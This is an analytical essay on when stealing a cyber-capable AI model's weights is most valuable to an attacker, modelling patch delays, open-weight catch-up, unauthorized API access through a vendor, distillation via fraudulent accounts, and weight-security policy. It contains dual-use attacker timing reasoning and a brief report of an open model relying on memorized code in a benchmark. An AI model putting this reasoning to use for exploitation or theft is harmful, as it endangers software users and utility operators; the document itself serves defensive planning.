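A theft can come too early to be worth much. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could find flaws but rarely exploit them, and that same month Mozilla fixed most of the flaws the model had found in Firefox. Someone who stole Opus 4.6 then would have had a few flaws that nobody else knew about and a model that its developer surpassed within two months.

The worst time for a theft is around the discovery threshold, just before or just after defenders get the model. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it on 7 April. A thief who had a copy in March could have searched the world's code while almost nobody was fixing the flaws the model could find. Each month of such a head start adds a full month to the thief's window. A thief who took the model in mid-April would have had nearly the same advantage, since hardly any fixes had come out.

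The third date is April 2027, a year after defenders began. How many flaws are left for a thief to find then depends on how quickly maintainers publish fixes and how quickly people install them.

### A model with two delays

Take all the flaws that the stolen model can find and exploit, and one computer that has them. Each flaw stays open while maintainers find it, confirm it and publish a fix, and then while the fix waits for someone to install it. Suppose maintainers publish fixes at a rate *f* per month and the computer's owner installs them at a rate *p* per month. The average waits are then 1/*f* and 1/*p* months. After *t* months, a share e^(−*ft*) of the flaws still has no published fix. Adding the flaws whose fixes are waiting to be installed, the share that a thief can still exploit is

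(*p* × e^(−*ft*) − *f* × e^(−*pt*)) / (*p* − *f*)

Let *f* be 0.5 and *p* be 0.2, so that a fix takes two months on average to appear and another five to reach the computer. Two months is a little less than the PHP team's 71 days. Five months is much longer than the 43 days the median organisation takes to finish installing fixes, but many organisations are slower.

| Months since defenders began | No fix published | Fix published, not installed | Total still exploitable |
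|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 61% | 35% | 96% |
| 3 | 22% | 54% | 77% |
| 6 | 5% | 42% | 47% |
| 12 | Under 1% | 15% | 15% |

(The figures are rounded, so the rows don't all add up exactly.)

The zero-days run out quickly, and after six months about nine-tenths of the flaws the thief can still use are known but unpatched. A weaker model that can read fixes could be enough for many of those. In June a weaker model could do only part of this work. When Xiao and colleagues gave several Claude models the same 18 Firefox fixes, Opus 4.8 triggered 11 of the errors, close to Mythos Preview's 14. But it turned far fewer of them into exploits than Mythos Preview did, and on Windows it triggered 15 of 21 flaws but completed no exploits. How much a late thief needs the stolen weights therefore depends on how good freely available models have become at turning flaws into exploits.

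The share of flaws still exploitable on a given day understates the benefit of stealing early, because an early thief also has longer to use each flaw. A flaw-month is one flaw that stays exploitable for one month. If the model can exploit 1,000 flaws, a thief who starts using it when defenders do gets 7,000 flaw-months, while one who starts a year later gets about 750, roughly a ninth as many. Even for the early thief, 5,000 of the 7,000 flaw-months come after the flaws' fixes are public.

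### When the date matters

The result depends heavily on the two rates. The last column below shows the flaw-months from a theft on the first day divided by those from a theft a year later.

| Case | *f* | *p* | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | Early theft compared with late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt patching | 0.5 | 0.5 | 56% | 20% | 2% | 100 times |
| Middle case | 0.5 | 0.2 | 77% | 47% | 15% | 9 times |
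| Slow-patching infrastructure | 0.5 | 0.05 | 93% | 82% | 61% | 1.8 times |
| Slow fixes | 0.03 | 0.2 | 98% | 93% | 80% | 1.4 times |

In the first row, half the fixes are installed within about 42 days, close to the recent median. (When *p* equals *f*, the formula becomes (1 + *ft*) × e^(−*ft*).) After a year of repair at these rates, a thief has almost no flaws left to exploit.

On slow-patching infrastructure, fixes take an average of 20 months to be installed. Xiao and colleagues write that industrial control systems and medical devices are slow to update partly because their operators may be able to stop them only at fixed times, or may depend on the vendor for new firmware. Because of these delays, a thief who wants to attack a water company has little reason to hurry.

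The value of 0.03 in the last row comes from Project Glasswing's queue of open-source flaw reports. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed about 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported over about two months. Between May and November, known fixes covered only about 3% of open reports per month. That rate is a rough lower bound, because Anthropic misses some fixes and some of its reports were wrong. But if it is roughly right for small open-source projects, 70% of their flaws would still be zero-days after a year.

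Swapping *f* and *p* doesn't change the formula's total, so the longer of the two delays largely decides how much remains. Constant rates are a simplification, because maintainers tend to fix the worst flaws first and people patch important systems first. The 15% left to a late thief would therefore contain a larger share of minor flaws and neglected machines than the original stock.

Some machines never get a fix. If they make up 10% of the total, the share still exploitable after a year in the middle case rises from 15% to 23%. Programmers also keep adding flaws. If they add 2% of the original stock each month, and defenders find and fix these at the same rates, the figure rises to about 35%. A thief can exploit the unfixed machines and the new flaws whatever the date of the theft, so both narrow the gap between early and late thefts.

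### One way in is enough

An attacker needs only one working flaw to get into a network. Suppose a company's systems originally had 20 flaws, any of which would have let the thief in. If each has a 15% chance of still being open after a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is open is 96%. With prompt patching, the chance that at least one is open is about 30%.

But the flaws on one computer are not independent, because updates arrive in bundles and a single installation may close all 20 flaws at once. In the extreme case, 15% of companies have every flaw open and the rest have none, so the thief gets into only 15% of them. The real share is somewhere between 15% and 96%. A thief willing to attack any company will find a vulnerable one either way, but a year's delay may be enough to keep the thief out of a particular, well-run target.

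This is also a reason to be careful with total flaw counts. If the stolen model can exploit 10,000 flaws but the thief has the staff to use only 100, the thief still has more than they can use after repairs cut the total to 1,500. Repairs hurt such a thief by closing the flaws in the best targets, long before every flaw is fixed.

### How long the thief has the only copy

A stolen model loses value as defenders patch software flaws, and also when an open-weight model that does the same job is released.

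The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British body that tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, measured this lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper compares open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI calls the gap "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models. This is close to the argument about theft, but it concerns models that their developers publish.

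AISI warned that the figure of 4 to 7 months did not predict how soon open models would match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. Results from the next open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, seem to support that warning. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench's 41 Chrome flaws. It never gained full control, while the leading US models did so on 20 of the flaws.

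Then Z.ai caught up much faster. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold the weights back for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. When Anthropic tested the published model on the same Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 completed 50 exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview completed 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that on a harder internal test GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while Kimi K3 and another open model scored zero. Anthropic benefits when open-weight rivals look dangerous, but these results mean that its restricted model had lost most of its lead in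 just under five months.

The lag depends on the skill. By Z.ai's own figures, in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 is slightly better than Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but far worse at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%). On multi-stage attacks, GLM-5.3 gave the security firm Irregular its best result yet from an open model, completing three of 13 scenarios at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of about eight months.

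Scores for finding flaws may overstate the open models' ability. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 used memorized parts of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Memorized code can help a model spot a planted change, but not a flaw that was always there. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test that avoids this problem by using newly written web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, and the five closed models did no better. These were small applications with 14 flaws each, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform on a browser or an operating system.

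Suppose the lag is five months. A thief who steals the model on the first day has five months without open-weight competition. A theft three months later leaves two months, and a theft after a year leaves none. When the five months end, 56% of the original flaws are still exploitable, though only 8% still lack a fix. The share still exploitable at the end of the lag is 66% if the lag is four months and 39% if it is seven.

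The date of the theft therefore matters even where repair is slow. A water company that takes 20 months to install a fix is nearly as exposed after a year as on the first day, but by then the stolen copy adds very little danger because any attacker can download a similar model. A late theft would still help an attacker to the extent that the stolen model remained better than the open ones, as the closed models of late 2026 still were at writing exploits.

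### What has happened since GLM-5.3

In May, Anthropic's researchers expected models like Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Judging by the exploit tests, GLM-5.3 reached that level in three or four months. Enough time has passed since then to see what people can do with it.

The clearest test concerns fixes that are public but have not reached users. The Russian news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) describes how Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the changes that Firefox's developers had since made to the public code. For all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, the model built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a web page. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours, and the report gives the cost as $1,000. The model also had to escape the browser's sandbox, which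 it did each time by rediscovering the same unpublished flaw. Mozilla closed that flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it.

An open-weight model can now exploit known unpatched flaws in one of the world's most carefully maintained programs. This supports the idea that a weaker model could replace the stolen one once fixes are out. But Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying the same thing on Chrome and failed. A thief with a stronger model might have succeeded.

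A few weeks before the PHP flaws became public, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and its weights had been public for over a month, yet he saw little evidence of new harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after October's run of serious flaws, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this argument but says he is nervous about it, and that "fine" understates the coming turbulence for anyone who had not expected any. He also points out that the Firefox attack works only if the attacker can get people to visit a prepared website.

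In the middle case, April and September were too different for his comparison to be a good test of the early-theft argument. Every flaw within the model's reach was a zero-day in April, but only 8% still were by September. If fixes were as slow as in small open-source projects, 86% would still have been zero-days in September, and the absence of a disaster would be stronger evidence for his view. A month or two is also a short time in which to notice careful spying like Buckeye's.

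Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, is more pessimistic. In October he wrote on X that things might get worse for some time and that stability might not return for about a year and a half (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic warns of growing cyber threat as AI discovers software vulnerabilities*). That would be April 2028, two years after defenders got Mythos Preview. By then about 1% of the original flaws remain exploitable in the middle case, 33% on slow-patching infrastructure and 57% with slow fixes. Clinton was especially worried about operators of water and electricity systems, who struggle to patch in time. On these figures, his estimate is longer than ordinary companies need but too short for those operators, unless they protect themselves in some other way.

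### Would a thief bother?

Tom's Hardware says that an unrestricted copy of GLM-5.3 would need an enormous amount of computing power to run at a workable level. The same objection applies to a stolen model. The hardware requirement probably rules out most criminals, but it is less of an obstacle for a state. OpenAI's search of the kernel cost $1.2 million, which is small for an intelligence agency, and a thief interested in only a few targets could spend far less.

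A shortage of skilled staff is becoming less of an obstacle. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of Z.ai's model, public information about two known flaws, and the model combined the flaws into a working exploit for Chrome. According to Kumari, this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's time, and it cost $20.40. Xiao and colleagues claim that one person without special expertise can now turn a month's fixes into exploits in an afternoon. The claim covers only writing exploits, but an intelligence agency already employs people who can carry out the rest of an attack.

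Stealing the weights also carries risks for the thief. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he calls hastily written, Dave Banerjee notes that AI companies would probably tighten their security after a theft, so attackers might have only "one chance", though he wouldn't be surprised if they had many. A state's diplomatic relations would also suffer if others learned that it had stolen an American model. If the state published the model or sold access to it, the developer could prove the theft, for example by entering a secret phrase that it had trained the model to respond to in a particular way.

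These risks make a thief more likely to keep quiet, and then nobody may tell vendors to hurry.

Banerjee also doubts that stolen weights are worth much. A thief couldn't undercut the developer by selling access, because the developer has more hardware and lower costs. The weights reveal the model's design but few of the methods used to train it. And if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, a buyer has little reason to pay for a stolen one. He sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model, but mainly if the model speeds up AI research.

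His list of possible misuses includes surveillance and weapons, but he doesn't discuss a stock of unfixed flaws. A lead of a couple of months is worth little to somebody who wants to run a business on the model, but with those flaws available it could be worth a great deal to somebody who can break into a hundred networks in that time and stay there after the owners patch. His point about unreleased models also becomes stronger, because nobody has begun to fix the flaws those models can find. But his argument about open models is right for the late thief, who would take a large risk to get something close to what anyone can download.

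### Access without theft

People can also use a restricted model without copying it. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, had been using Mythos Preview since Anthropic announced it two weeks earlier. The Next Web says they apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. One member's job at an outside contractor gave the group part of the access it needed, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. The group used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

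Calif took about two weeks to go from starting its audit of PHP to a working exploit, so a hostile group with the same access could have got something valuable out of it. The group that actually had this access showed Bloomberg what it was doing, and Anthropic could have shut it out at any time. Anthropic could not do that to a thief who had the weights.

Attackers may sometimes need only an ordinary account, not a stolen model. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that in May Google confirmed the first known case of a criminal using an AI model to find a zero-day, build an exploit and use it. The flaw let the attacker bypass two-factor authentication. But searching the world's software for flaws would be much harder to hide from the company running the model than finding one.

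A competitor can also try distillation, which means training a cheaper model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. For most skills, distillation would be much easier than stealing the weights, but it may work badly for writing exploits because Anthropic's filters block those requests. The Decoder suggests this as one reason why Kimi K3 was so much better at general tasks than at exploits. If so, exploit writing, the skill that gives a thief the greatest advantage, is also one of the hardest to get without the weights.

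### Does the window reopen?

The calculation so far covers one model and the flaws it can find. A stronger model can find flaws that the first one can't, and the timeline starts over for those.

How much it starts again depends on how many new flaws each model can find. In Firefox, GPT-6 Cyber found 45% as many high-severity flaws as Mythos Preview had, which gives a rough figure. The table assumes that a new model appears every six months, that each can find 45% as many new flaws as the one before, and that a thief steals each model on its first day. It shows the flaws the thief can exploit on that day, in the middle case, as a percentage of what the first thief found. The last column instead assumes that every model can find as many new flaws as the first, which is closer to what has happened in the Linux kernel.

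| Month of theft | Each model opens 45% as many | Each model opens as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 92% | 147% |
| 12 | 56% | 162% |
| 18 | 30% | 166% |

Even on the more hopeful assumption, that each model exposes fewer new flaws than the last, a thief who waits six months and steals the second model finds almost as many unpatched flaws as the first thief did. About half are left over from the first round, and the rest are new. After a year and a half, a theft yields less than a third of the original number. If every model exposes as many new flaws as the first, the number available to a thief never shrinks.

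The 45% comes from two searches of one browser by different companies, so it could easily be wrong. Mozilla is also unusually good at fixing flaws. Still, the calculation shows that "one-time or recurring" is a matter of degree, and that a thief with a single chance would probably do better to take the newest model than to rush to steal an old one.

Some companies already plan for repeated rounds. The chief technology officer of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, expects open-weight models to catch up with today's best closed ones while the closed ones move ahead again. Vercel's *Everything hackable will get hacked* says that the company reviews all its most important code every quarter and whenever a stronger model becomes available, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars each time. A large company can easily afford this, but a volunteer who maintains a library can't, and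 the thief can choose to search the volunteer's code instead.

### Protecting the weights and shortening the delays

If the early-theft argument is right, a developer should guard a model's weights most tightly before announcing the model, when nobody outside the company has started fixing the flaws it can find. Strict security is inconvenient then, because the developer's own researchers are testing the model and the company may be in a hurry to release it. The protection should stay strict until fixes have reached most users or an open-weight model has caught up. After that, the developer's security effort is better spent on the model's successor.

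Early access lets defenders start repairs sooner, and it seems to increase the number of flaws that companies find. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a post about a paper that compared 13 firms in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected, or 36 extra per firm each month. The gain was about 40% when they were compared with 26 large firms outside China, which is probably the fairer comparison. Anthropic also chose the 13 firms, so they may have been the ones most able to use the model.

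Restricting the model to a few partners leaves other defenders without it. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complains that defenders lost access to the strongest model just as attackers gained a nearly comparable one that nobody can switch off. According to Vercel, many teams were waiting for Mythos when they could have been searching their code with models they already had. But each additional partner gives attackers another way to reach the model, and the April group got in through a vendor. The developer can limit that danger by letting partners use the model over a network without holding the weights, so that closing a breached partner's account ends the intruder's access.

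A head start also helps some defenders far more than others. If a thief steals the model three months after defenders get it, 77% of the flaws remain exploitable in the middle case, but 93% remain so on slow-patching infrastructure. Operators of that infrastructure need faster patch installation more than earlier discovery. The table below gives the share of flaws still exploitable after a year if defenders double one of the two rates.

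| Case | No change | Fixes published twice as fast | Fixes installed twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 15% | 11% | 3% |
| Slow-patching infrastructure | 61% | 58% | 38% |
| Slow fixes | 80% | 66% | 75% |

For most organisations, and above all for hospitals and utilities, the money should go into installing fixes. For small open-source projects, it should go to the people who write and review fixes, because faster installation helps little when there are so few fixes to install.

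Publishing more fixes also gives attackers more to read unless users receive those fixes sooner. Epoch AI therefore recommends that developers shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, and avoid simultaneously publishing fixes for flaws that an attacker could combine. Mozilla has moved its small Firefox updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Xiao and colleagues also propose rewriting critical parts of programs in languages that prevent memory errors and adding defences that block a whole class of exploits, so that fewer flaws need fixing.

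None of this helps much with machines that nobody will update. For those, Clinton advises blocking outside access to the most sensitive networks. An operator can do that without waiting for a fix, and it works against flaws only the thief knows about, provided the thief isn't already inside.
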